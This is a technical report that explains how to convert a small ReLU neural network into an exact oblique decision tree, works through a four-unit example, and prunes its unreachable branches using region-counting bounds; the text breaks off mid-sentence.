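# Converting a small ReLU network into an exact decision tree and pruning its redundant branches

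## ReLU networks, sign tests and decision trees

A ReLU network is a neural network built from rectified linear units. It computes a piecewise linear function, which divides the input space into finitely many regions and, within each region, outputs a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A series of yes/no tests determines which region an input lies in. Arranging these tests as a decision tree, with one such weighted sum at the end of each path, gives a tree whose output equals the network's for every possible input.

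A reader can follow a path through a decision tree and see which conditions led to an output, which is hard to do from a table of weights. But a direct translation doubles the number of paths with every unit, so a network of 20 units gives 2^20 paths, a little over a million. Most of these paths combine contradictory conditions, such as x < 0 and x > 1, and removing them doesn't change the function. For a small network, the pruned tree can be short enough to read.

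### Units, signs and regions

A unit computes its pre-activation, z, by multiplying each input by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. ReLU is the activation function max(0, z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A common variant, leaky ReLU, keeps a small slope on the negative side. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, write it as max(ηz, z) for a positive number η. With η = 0.1, a pre-activation of −2 becomes −0.2 instead of 0. The conversion to a decision tree relies on the fact that both functions consist of two straight pieces that meet at z = 0.

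For example, a ReLU unit with inputs a and b and pre-activation z = 3a − 2b + 1 outputs 3a − 2b + 1 where z is positive and 0 everywhere else. (A leaky unit with η = 0.1 would output 0.3a − 0.2b + 0.1 instead of 0.) The unit is linear once the sign of z is fixed, but not as a whole, because its graph has a crease along the line z = 0. "Linear" here means a weighted sum plus a constant, which mathematicians call affine, and the 0 output qualifies as a sum with every weight equal to zero. The unit's sign test is the question of whether z is greater than zero. Authors differ on whether z = 0 counts as a yes. Here it counts as a no, but the choice never affects the output because both formulas give 0 at that point.

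Running every sign test in a network on one input produces a list of answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This list is the input's activation pattern, and all the inputs that share a pattern make up an activation region. Within a region, each unit always uses the same one of its two linear formulas. A weighted sum of linear functions is also linear, so the whole network computes a single linear function there. The region's borders are flat because, with the earlier signs fixed, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input and equals zero along a straight line or flat plane. The region is therefore a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape without dents, which may extend to infinity.

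Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, draw the regions for a toy network with two inputs, two units in its first hidden layer and four in its second. The first-layer units cut a square of inputs along its diagonals into four quarters. In the top quarter both units are on, and the second-layer units cut it into 11 pieces. The left and right quarters, where only one first-layer unit is on, are cut into five pieces each. The bottom quarter stays whole because both first-layer units output zero there, so the second layer receives the same values throughout. That makes 22 regions, whereas six units could in principle produce 64 on/off patterns.

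### A network small enough to follow by hand

The following network is the example throughout this report. It has one input x, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and one output y. Each ReLU unit outputs h = max(0, z).

- First layer: z1 = x and z2 = x − 1
- Second layer: z3 = h1 − 2·h2 − 1/2 and z4 = h2 − 1
- Output: y = 2·h3 + h4

A forward pass computes y layer by layer. At x = 0.75 the first unit in the first layer is on and the second is off, since 0.75 − 1 is negative. The second layer therefore receives 0.75 and 0. At x = 3 both first-layer units are on.

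| | x = 0.75 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| z1, z2 | 0.75, −0.25 | 3, 2 |
| h1, h2 | 0.75, 0 | 3, 2 |
| z3, z4 | 0.25, −1 | −1.5, 1 |
| h3, h4 | 0.25, 0 | 0, 1 |
| y | 0.5 | 1 |
| activation pattern | 1010 | 1101 |

Moving x slightly away from 0.75 changes the numbers in the middle column that depend on x, but not the pattern. While the pattern is 1010, h1 = x and h2 = 0, so h3 = x − 1/2 and y = 2x − 1. The pattern is 1010 for 1/2 < x ≤ 1, so 2x − 1 can replace the network on that interval.

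### Decision trees and oblique tests

A decision tree starts at a single node, the root. Each inner node holds a test, and the result selects a branch that leads to another test or to a leaf, which returns an output. Textbook trees store a class label or a fixed number in each leaf, whereas a tree made from a ReLU network stores a linear function of the input, called the leaf function.

An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether income is above 30,000 or whether age is below 40. In a plane with income on one axis and age on the other, every such test is a vertical or horizontal cut. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, as in 0.4·income − 1.1·debt > 2, and its cut can run at any angle. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) calls trees with oblique tests multivariate and points out that a tree with one-input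 tests would need infinitely many rules to reproduce a slanted boundary. It can only approximate the slope with a staircase of ever smaller steps.

A pre-activation normally combines several inputs, so sign tests are oblique, and the exact tree of a ReLU network is an oblique tree. This makes the tree harder to read, since a condition on a weighted sum of 13 medical measurements is much harder to understand than a condition on blood pressure. The running example avoids this problem only because it has a single input, so each test compares x with a number.

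### Imitating a network and converting it

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method for turning trained networks into readable rules to 1988. It describes a busy decade after that, then a decline, then a revival once interpretability became a concern again. The field still uses labels from a 1995 taxonomy. Decompositional methods use the weights to derive rules for individual units, then combine those rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and train a readable model on its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

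TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is a good example of the pedagogical kind. (*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) credits them with introducing the whole approach in 1994.) TREPAN grows a decision tree on the network's answers instead of the true labels. In an ordinary tree, few training examples reach the deep nodes, which leaves little data for choosing tests there. TREPAN therefore generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and queries the network about them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 examples. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 inner nodes to keep them readable.

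They then measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same class. Fidelity on four data sets ranged from 85.7% for recognising DNA sequences called promoters to 95.9% for predicting party from congressional votes. The trees were at most three percentage points less accurate than the networks at predicting the correct class.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, is more critical of a later tree of this type, by Frosst and Hinton, arguing that such trees perform poorly because they only approximate the network. TREPAN's accuracy figures suggest that this claim is too broad, at least for small tabular datasets. A more serious problem with imitation is that fidelity is measured only on a sample. Even a tree with 100% fidelity may differ from the network on other inputs, which matters to anyone checking whether the network can ever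 give a certain output. An exact conversion rewrites the network's own arithmetic, so algebra guarantees that the tree and the network agree on all inputs, and testing is needed only to catch programming and rounding errors.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compares LIME with the paper's own method, OpenBox, on networks that classify pictures of clothing. LIME, a popular method, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around a single input, while OpenBox computes the linear function of the region the input lies in. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for ankle boots against bags and far off for coats against pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

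Imitation still has two advantages over exact conversion. It works on any model that can be queried, and the user can set the size of the tree in advance, whereas an exact tree has to be as large as the function requires.

### From rules to linear pieces to trees

Early methods that used a network's weights did not produce exact trees, mostly because the networks of the time used activations that were not piecewise linear. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), existing decompositional methods assume a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose activation is a smooth S-shaped curve.

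*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a method that analyses the network as a whole and proves that a proposed rule holds for it. The method uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear inequalities. To prove that every input in a box belongs to a class, it assumes that one does not and narrows the possible range of each unit until it reaches a contradiction. Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled a robot arm mounted on a table, where some joint positions would drive the arm into the tabletop. One rule, with conditions on only two joint angles, certified 17.1% of all configurations as safe. However, 10,000 rules together covered only 84.4% of the space, and Thrun observed that no finite number could cover all of it, because the boundary between safe and unsafe was curved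 and the rules were boxes. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules for arbitrary networks would ever exist.

By the end of the decade, others were using more flexible shapes than boxes. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, traced sets of outputs backwards through a network as unions of polyhedra and obtained rules of arbitrarily high fidelity. Melnik and Pollack (1999) extracted the decision regions of networks made of threshold units, which are either on or off. These regions have flat sides, so a finite description of them can be complete.

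With ReLU, mainstream networks began to divide their input space into regions with flat boundaries. Balestriero and Baraniuk showed that a large class of deep networks, including convolutional ones, are compositions of max-affine spline operators, which take the largest of several linear functions. Within each region, the output is therefore a linear function of the input. Chu and colleagues proved that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope and that the network is equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one per polytope. Sudjianto and colleagues gave the formulas for each region's weights and constant, and applied them to a credit-risk model for home lending.

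These works give a collection of regions, each with its own formula. A tree organizes the same regions so that those whose patterns begin alike share the first part of their path. Nguyen and colleagues built such a tree by testing the units one at a time, layer by layer, and discarding any path whose conditions conflict. Aytekin reached the same equivalence by multiplying weight matrices and extended it to convolutional and recurrent networks, acknowledging the overlap with the earlier papers. Aytekin's title refers to all neural networks, and the proof covers those with smooth activations by treating each activation as having infinitely many linear pieces. A single smooth unit then needs infinitely many branches, so the useful result is the one for piecewise linear units.

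In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) found that previous constructions lacked either adequate proof or practical code. They gave a derivation that handles bias terms and more general piecewise linear activations, and a faster algorithm, but they expect image networks to remain difficult.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes a function-preserving conversion of ReLU networks into logical formulas rather than trees, using a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. *Editable XAI* (2026) converts a user-written decision tree exactly into a neural network, but relies on approximate distillation to convert a network into a tree.

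## Unfolding a network into a tree of sign tests

A ReLU unit multiplies its pre-activation by 1 if the sign test finds it positive and by 0 otherwise. The rest of the network only multiplies by constant weights and adds. Once the sign test results up to a given layer are known, the next layer's pre-activations are therefore affine functions of the input, and its sign tests are linear inequalities. The conversion repeats this step for each layer until it reaches the output.

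### Effective weights

In the running example, suppose that the first unit is on and the second is off, so h1 = x and h2 = 0. Then z3 = h1 − 2·h2 − 1/2 = x − 1/2, and z4 = h2 − 1 = −1. If both units are on, h2 is x − 1 instead, so z3 = x − 2(x − 1) − 1/2 = 3/2 − x and z4 = x − 2. The third unit's weights on h1 and h2 are fixed, but its formula in x depends on which earlier units are on. The weight on x and the constant in that formula are the unit's effective weights.

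In larger networks, matrices keep the bookkeeping short. Let Wₖ hold the weights of layer k, with one row per unit, and let bₖ hold the biases. (Subscripts on W, D, A, b and c count layers, while those on z, h and s count units.) The slopes go into a diagonal matrix Dₖ, which has each unit's 1 or 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the layer's pre-activations by Dₖ then has the same effect as applying ReLU. If the pre-activations of layer k are Aₖx + cₖ, those of the next layer are Wₖ₊₁Dₖ(Aₖx + cₖ) + bₖ₊₁. Separating the part with x from the constant part gives a recursion:

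- A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁
- Aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖAₖ
- cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖcₖ + bₖ₊₁

When the first unit is on and the second is off, D₁ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal, so W₂D₁ is W₂ with its second column, the weights on h2, set to zero. The recursion gives A₂ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (−1/2, −1), the same two rules we found by substituting by hand. Applying the same step to the output layer gives the A and c of the leaf function.

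Published versions differ mainly in how they treat the biases. Aytekin omits them from the formulas and notes that an extra input with the constant value 1 can replace them. Monke and colleagues give the full construction, which adds a row to each weight matrix to pass the 1 to the next layer.

Differentiation is a quicker way to find a unit's rule within a region. The effective weights are the derivatives of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the inputs, and the constant is what remains of the pre-activation after subtracting the weighted inputs. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) defines its tree's tests this way. At x = 3 in the running example, z3 is −1.5 and its derivative with respect to x is −1. Its effective weight is therefore −1 and its constant is −1.5 + 3 = 1.5, which again gives the rule 3/2 − x.

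### Building the tree

The full algorithm has four steps.

1. Start with the weights and biases of the first layer.
2. Give each unit in the layer one level of the tree. Every node on that level holds the unit's sign test and has a yes branch and a no branch.
3. After the layer's last unit, each path carries a complete list of answers for that layer. Use the list to compute the next layer's effective weights, separately for each path.
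4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 through the hidden layers. Then compute the output layer's formula for each path and store it in the leaf.

The tree can test the units within a layer in any order, since none of them feeds into another. It must still go through the layers in order, because the formula for a second-layer test in terms of x depends on the results of the first-layer tests.

Aytekin gives two versions of the procedure. The first computes effective weights only along the path a single input takes, so it doesn't need a stored tree. The second writes out every path in a tree with one level per hidden unit, so a network of M hidden units gives 2^M leaves.

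The running example has four hidden units, so its tree has four levels of tests. The root tests x > 0. Both nodes below it test x > 1, because z2 belongs to the same layer as z1 and doesn't depend on it. Below those, the rules for z3 and z4 depend on the first two answers. At the leaves, the output formula y = 2·h3 + h4 becomes y = 2·s3·z3 + s4·z4, where s3 and s4 are the answers (1 or 0) for the last two units. The last four columns of the table below give the leaf function for each pair of answers s3, s4.

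| s1, s2 | z3 | z4 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1, 0 | x − 1/2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2x − 1 | 2x − 2 |
| 0, 1 | 3/2 − 2x | x − 2 | 0 | x − 2 | 3 − 4x | 1 − 3x |
| 1, 1 | 3/2 − x | x − 2 | 0 | x − 2 | 3 − 2x | 1 − x |

The four levels contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 tests, so the tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves. For x = 0.75, the first two answers are yes and no, which leads to the second row. There z3 = 0.25 gives yes and z4 = −1 gives no, so the leaf function is 2x − 1 and the output is 0.5. For x = 3, the first two answers are both yes, which leads to the last row. There z3 = −1.5 gives no and z4 = 1 gives yes, so the leaf function is x − 2 and the output is 1. Both outputs match the forward pass.

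After two no answers, the third test is whether −1/2 > 0, which doesn't depend on x. The answer is always no, but the unfolding writes out both branches of every test, including those that no input can reach.

The table also helps to check a published version of the algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues print a procedure that turns each leaf into a rule, and its inequalities are the wrong way round. It attaches the condition z > 0 to units whose recorded answer is 0, and z ≤ 0 to units whose answer is 1. This contradicts the paper's own definition of ReLU and its explanation that 1 marks an active unit. The correct steps are:

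- If the recorded answer is 0, add the condition z ≤ 0 and set the unit's outgoing weights to zero.
- If the recorded answer is 1, add the condition z > 0 and leave the outgoing weights alone.

The printed procedure does set the outgoing weights to zero for the right answer, 0. Anyone who follows it literally will therefore switch off the units that should be on. In the running example, x = 0.75 would go to leaf 0111 and return −1.25 instead of 0.5. The same swap appears in the paper's procedure for Extended C-Net, a hybrid method that fits an ordinary decision tree to the outputs of the last hidden layer.

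### Why the tree is exact

The proof takes an arbitrary input x and shows, layer by layer, that the formulas along its path through the tree give the same pre-activations as the network.

The tree and the network compute the same pre-activations for x in the first layer because both use W₁ and b₁. Suppose they agree in layer k. The tree's sign tests then have the same results as the network's, so Dₖ holds the slopes that the network uses at x, and Dₖ times the pre-activations equals the layer's output. The tree and the network both multiply this output by Wₖ₊₁ and add bₖ₊₁, so they also agree in layer k + 1. By induction, they agree in every layer, including the output layer, whose formula is the leaf function. Each test has exactly one result for x, so x reaches exactly one leaf.

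The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, the tree and the network round differently because they multiply in a different order. Monke and colleagues report that the outputs agree to machine precision. Rounding can still put an input very close to a border in the neighbouring leaf. This barely changes a regression network's output, since the two leaf functions meet at the border, but a classifier's label could change if the input also lies on the boundary between two classes.

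*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same result through symbolic execution, a software analysis technique that runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. The procedure tracks the part of the network still to run, and the linear function and conditions accumulated so far. A linear layer updates the function. A ReLU unit splits the run into two copies. One adds the condition that the unit's value is at least zero, and the other adds the condition that it is negative and sets the value to zero. The paper proves that the collected conditions divide the input space into polyhedra at every depth, without gaps or overlaps, and that a numerical run agrees with the matching symbolic run at every step.

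Their condition for "on" is z ≥ 0 instead of z > 0, as it is for Lee and Jaakkola. Schlüter and colleagues' own example shows what difference this makes. The function |a − b| is a continuous version of exclusive or: it gives 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the unit square and 1 at the other two. Two ReLU units compute it, with pre-activations a − b and b − a, and the output adds their results. The tree has four leaves:

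- 10, with leaf function a − b
- 01, with leaf function b − a
- 11, with leaf function (a − b) + (b − a) = 0
- 00, with leaf function 0

On the line a = b, both pre-activations are zero. Under the z ≥ 0 convention, this line belongs to leaf 11 and no input reaches 00, while under the z > 0 convention, it belongs to 00 and no input reaches 11. The output on the line is 0 either way, but with a threshold unit, which jumps from 0 to 1, the choice of convention could change the output.

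Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, state as a formal theorem that every feedforward ReLU network has a multivariate regression tree with the same output at every input. The theorem is correct, but two details of the argument need correcting. Their formula for a unit that is off reverses the sign of the weights but not that of the bias. For z2 = x − 1 this gives x < −1, but the unit is off for all x ≤ 1. Their proof also matches the vertices of the tree one to one with the units of the network, but each unit needs a whole level of the tree, so the running example has 15 tests for its four units.

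### Leaky ReLU, offsets and smooth activations

Leaky ReLU changes only the diagonal of Dₖ, which holds η instead of 0 for units whose answer is no. The tree keeps the same number of tests and leaves, but it may divide the input space differently. With η = 0.1 in the running example, a unit that is off still passes a tenth of its signal to later units, so the rule for z3 after two no answers is −0.1x − 0.3 instead of the constant −1/2. This is positive when x is below −3, so some inputs now reach a branch that was impossible with ReLU.

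*AffineLens* (2026) describes a wider class, piecewise affine neural networks, which alternate affine maps with piecewise linear activations. The tree construction extends to this class with a correction that Aytekin's derivation lacks. Aytekin treats any piecewise linear activation as multiplication by a slope. This works for ReLU and leaky ReLU because each piece of these functions lies on a line through the origin. It fails for hard tanh, which returns −1 below −1, z between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. At z = 3 the slope is 0, so multiplying by it gives 0, but the true output is 1.

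Monke and colleagues add the missing offset, writing the activation's output on each piece as slope times z plus an offset. For the top piece of hard tanh, the slope is 0 and the offset is 1. If δₖ is the list of offsets in layer k, the recursion for the constants becomes cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁(Dₖcₖ + δₖ) + bₖ₊₁, and the recursion for Aₖ₊₁ is unchanged. Hard tanh has three pieces, so each node needs three branches, or two ordinary tests in a row that compare the same weighted sum with −1 and with 1. For an activation with r pieces, M units give r^M leaves.

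For smooth activations such as tanh, no finite tree of this kind can be exact, because each leaf computes an affine function and tanh is curved. Aytekin concedes that the infinitely wide tree for such activations "might not be a useful result". It would have a separate branch for every possible value of the pre-activation, so a person would learn no more from reading it than from evaluating the network one input at a time.

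The practical alternative is to replace the smooth activation with a piecewise linear approximation and convert that network exactly. For tanh, straight segments half a unit wide between −3 and 3, with a constant on either side, give 14 pieces that stay within about 0.024 of the function. The error for the whole network can be larger, since later weights may amplify the errors of early layers. Four such units give 14^4 = 38,416 leaves, compared with 16 for four ReLU units. The approximation also needs the offset term, because most of its pieces do not pass through the origin. Aytekin's suggestion of quantized activations with a few linear pieces therefore depends on the correction by Monke and colleagues, who describe the smooth case as an approximation.

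### Turning the output into a decision

In a regression network, the leaf function is the prediction. Classifiers need one more step, and it differs between two classes and several.

A network for two classes usually ends in a sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. The sigmoid always rises and equals 0.5 at a score of zero, so a probability above 0.5 corresponds to a score above zero. One extra oblique test at the end of each path, which checks the sign of the score, therefore gives the class. For another cut-off p, the score has to exceed ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for a probability of 0.9. To get the probability, Monke and colleagues apply the final activation to the value of the leaf function. The result is exact even though the sigmoid is smooth, because no sign test comes after it.

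With several classes, the network computes one score per class and picks the largest (argmax). A softmax turns the scores into probabilities but keeps their order, so it doesn't affect the choice. Within an activation region every score is linear in the input, so the difference between two scores is also linear, and its sign shows which is larger. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) add such comparisons below the sign tests in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*. They call the result a soft decision tree because each node passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, but the node then compares the sigmoid's output with 0.5, which is equivalent to testing the sign of the weighted sum.

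A small example network has inputs a and b and one hidden unit with pre-activation b. Its three classes have scores 0.001, 0 and h, where h is the hidden unit's output. If b ≤ 0, then h is 0, so class 1 has the highest score and the path ends. If b > 0, then h equals b, and a second test compares b with 0.001. The tree has three leaves and never chooses class 2.

At b = 0.001, classes 1 and 3 tie. The two leaves carry different labels, so the tree must break ties in the same way as the network. Chang and colleagues assume this, and in their example they assign ties to the lowest-numbered class. However, their printed test is whether 0.001 − b is positive, which assigns the tie to class 3. Testing whether b − 0.001 is positive assigns it to class 1, as intended.

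### Other kinds of layer

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. The sum of two linear functions is linear, so the recursion only gains a term. In Aytekin's formula, WD becomes I + WD, where I is the identity matrix.

Aytekin also argues that popular normalisation layers are linear after training and can merge into a neighbouring layer. This is true of batch normalisation, which then uses stored averages, but not of layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation it computes for each input.

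A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Monke and colleagues flatten the image into a list and write the layer as one large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. The ordinary recursion then applies. Each filter position requires one sign test, so a single 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image adds 26 × 26 = 676 levels to the tree.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, becomes a set of pairwise comparisons like those for argmax. Ranking the four values of a 2 × 2 patch takes six comparisons, but Monke and colleagues note that the tree needs fewer nodes if it records only the largest value.

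A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at each time step. Writing out the steps gives an ordinary deep network that uses the same weights at every step, so the tree has one level per unit per step. For example, 10 units over 50 steps give 500 levels. Recurrent networks often use tanh, which a tree of sign tests can only approximate.

The construction doesn't apply to layers that multiply two activations together. Villani and McBurney examine the long short-term memory cell, a recurrent unit whose gates multiply signals, and show that the decomposition produces higher-order terms. The product of two linear functions of x contains x², so later tests compare a curved function with zero, and the regions no longer have flat sides. The attention layers in language models also multiply activations, so the conversion doesn't apply to them either.

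### Why the tree is so much larger than the network

The running example has 13 weights and biases, including zeros. Its full tree has 15 tests and 16 leaf functions. Every test and leaf function has a weight and a constant, so the tree has 62 numbers in total. The gap between the tree's size and the network's roughly doubles with each added unit, although the tree contains no information that the network lacks.

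The difference comes from repetition. All four rules for z3 follow from a single formula:

z3 = −1/2 + s1·x − 2·s2·(x − 1)

The network stores this formula once, but the tree stores the result for every combination of s1 and s2. In general, a unit that comes after M others needs 2^M versions of its rule.

Lee and Jaakkola describe this sharing precisely. They study what they call locally constant networks, which take the activation pattern of a ReLU network and look up a fixed output for it in a table. Such a network corresponds to an oblique decision tree with a constant in each leaf. They prove that the two classes of model can represent exactly the same functions. To turn a tree into a network, they use one hidden layer with a unit for every test. To turn a network into a tree, they arrange the units one per layer and unfold them as above. (Since the output is a table entry for each pattern,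 the two sides of a border need not agree, and here the convention at zero can change the output on the border itself.)

M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves and 2^M − 1 tests, so 12 units can represent 4,095 tests. But they can't represent every tree of that depth, because the weights of tests on the same level are related. Lee and Jaakkola prove that if two paths of equal length differ in only one answer, the weights of their next tests differ only by a multiple of the weights of the test where the answers differ.

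One of their toy networks has two inputs and starts with the test x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0. The second test is −4x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0 if the first fails and −3x2 + 8 ≥ 0 if it passes. Subtracting the left-hand side of the "fails" version from that of the "passes" version gives 4x1 − 4x2 + 4, which is four times the left-hand side of the first test. Turning a unit on adds a constant multiple of its pre-activation to the tests that come after it. In an unrestricted oblique tree, the two versions of the second test could have any weights.

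This restriction can help when the aim is to learn a tree from data. Lee and Jaakkola trained locally constant networks to predict properties of molecules and compared them with three methods that grow decision trees directly. On 41,127 molecules labelled for activity against HIV, their networks reached an AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.728, compared with 0.636 for the best of the other methods. On a regression task, predicting how strongly molecules bind to proteins, the networks' error was only slightly lower, at 1.508 compared with 1.530. Lee and Jaakkola attribute the advantage to the shared weights, which limit overfitting and let the network learn tests on branches that no training example reaches.

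## Why many branches can never be reached

In the full tree of the running example, inputs can reach only six of the 16 leaves. The paths to the other ten contain conditions that contradict one another. In a larger tree, the number of reachable leaves depends mostly on how many inputs the network has.

### From 16 leaves to six

The first contradiction appears at the second test. An input that fails x > 0 cannot pass x > 1, so no input starts with the answers 01, and the four leaves below that branch can be pruned.

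After 00, both later rules are constants, z3 = −1/2 and z4 = −1. Neither is positive, so every input with x ≤ 0 ends at leaf 0000 and three more leaves go. After 10, the rule z3 = x − 1/2 can have either sign, but z4 is still −1, which rules out the two leaves where the last answer is yes. After 11, both rules depend on x. A yes for z3 needs x < 3/2 and a yes for z4 needs x > 2, so leaf 1111 goes too. Six leaves remain:

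| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Leaf function |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 < x ≤ 1/2 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 < x ≤ 1 | 2x − 1 |
| 1110 | 1 < x < 3/2 | 3 − 2x |
| 1100 | 3/2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 0 |
| 1101 | x > 2 | x − 2 |

Pruning also reduces the number of tests, from 15 to five. Four of the removed tests lie on branches that no input enters, and the other six are forced, meaning they give the same answer for every input that reaches them. The pruned tree first compares x with 0 and then with 1. After these two comparisons, inputs up to 1 need one more, with 1/2. Inputs above 1 need a comparison with 3/2 and, if they are at least 3/2, another with 2.

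A test can be forced even when its rule varies with x, though this is harder to spot than when the rule is constant. Suppose the units are leaky, with a slope of 0.3 on the negative side. After 00, h1 is 0.3x and h2 is 0.3x − 0.3, so the third unit's rule becomes z3 = 0.1 − 0.3x. This is at least 0.1 for every x ≤ 0, so the answer is always yes. At the same node, the answer is always no with ordinary ReLU and can be either with the slope of 0.1 used earlier. For a general slope η, the rule is 2η − 1/2 − ηx, and the answer is always yes once η exceeds 1/4.

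With a slope of 0.3, the running example has five reachable leaves. Aytekin trained a network with the same layout and slope to approximate y = x² on 5,000 points between −2.5 and 2.5, and pruning also reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five. One node in that tree tested whether x < 0.32, but only inputs below −1.16 could reach it, so the test was always true and the false branch could never be reached.

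Whether a test is forced depends on the inputs that reach it as well as on its rule. Chang and colleagues add a node for a unit's sign test only if some of the inputs reaching it make the unit's value positive and others make it negative. Montens (2026) describes this geometrically in *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*. The conditions on a path define a polyhedron of inputs. The next unit's zero line (or plane, with more inputs) either cuts this polyhedron into two smaller ones or misses it, leaving the whole polyhedron on one side.

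### Contradictions that need three or more conditions

Comparing conditions two at a time is enough to find every contradiction in the running example, but not with two inputs. For example, suppose a layer has three units with pre-activations x1, x2 and x1 + x2 + 1. The lines where these equal zero divide the plane into a triangle and six unbounded pieces, so seven of the eight patterns occur. The missing pattern is 110, which requires x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0. Any two of these conditions can hold together, so comparing pairs doesn't reveal the contradiction.

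Any two of these conditions are compatible:

- The point (1, 1) satisfies x1 > 0 and x2 > 0.
- The point (1, −3) satisfies x1 > 0 and x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0.
- The point (−3, 1) satisfies x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 + 1 ≤ 0.

The contradiction appears only when all three conditions are combined. Adding the first two gives x1 + x2 > 0, so x1 + x2 + 1 is greater than 1, but the third condition requires it to be zero or less.

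Helly's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, implies that any contradictory list of conditions on d inputs contains a group of at most d + 1 conditions that cannot all be true together. That group has at most two conditions for one input and three for two inputs, but it can have up to 14 for a model with 13 medical measurements. Checking every group of 14 would be slow, so software tests all the conditions on a path at once by solving a linear program.

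### How many patterns one layer can have

A formula gives the largest possible number of reachable patterns for a single layer. It is easiest to derive with two inputs, where each unit's zero set is a line. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once, so the crossing points divide it into at most k + 1 pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so the new line adds at most k + 1 regions.

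The plane starts as one region and the nth line adds at most n more, so ten lines divide it into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 56 regions. Ten units with two inputs can therefore produce at most 56 of the 1,024 patterns of ten 0s and 1s. The tenth level of the full tree has 512 tests, and at most ten of them can separate any inputs.

With d inputs, each zero set is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece again splits one region. If R(m, d) is the largest number of regions for m units and d inputs, then

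R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m:

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, d).

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) credits this result to Zaslavsky (1975). The three-line example reaches the maximum of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. A layer has fewer regions than the maximum only if its hyperplanes are in a special position, for example if two are parallel or if three lines meet at one point. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that random weights practically never produce such a position, so for one layer the formula usually gives the actual number of regions.

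| Inputs | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 56 | 211 |
| 3 | 176 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 638 | 21,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 616,666 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

In the last row, no branches can be pruned. If there are at least as many inputs as units and the units' weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then for any pre-activation values we choose, some input produces them. Every combination of signs is therefore possible.

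Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters already gives at least 2^64 branches, and adds that removing contradictory rules may shrink the tree without loss. It certainly does when the network has two inputs, because at most 2,081 of the layer's activation patterns can then occur. But if the input is a 784-pixel image and the 64 units are fully connected to it, all 2^64 patterns will normally occur, so exact pruning removes nothing from the first layer.

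The argument assumes that inputs can take any value. Pixels and physical measurements have limits, and the inputs that produce a given pattern may lie outside them. For instance, if x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, then x1 + x2 + 1 is always positive, so the branch for negative values can never be reached. Adding the limits to every path as extra conditions can therefore remove more branches, but the pruned tree then equals the network only within those limits.

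### What further layers add

In a deeper network, the zero set of a later unit can bend where it meets the border of an earlier one. Within a single region of the earlier layers, however, it is flat. The one-layer formula therefore limits how many pieces the next layer can cut each region into, and multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network. For L layers, with nₖ units in layer k, the bound is

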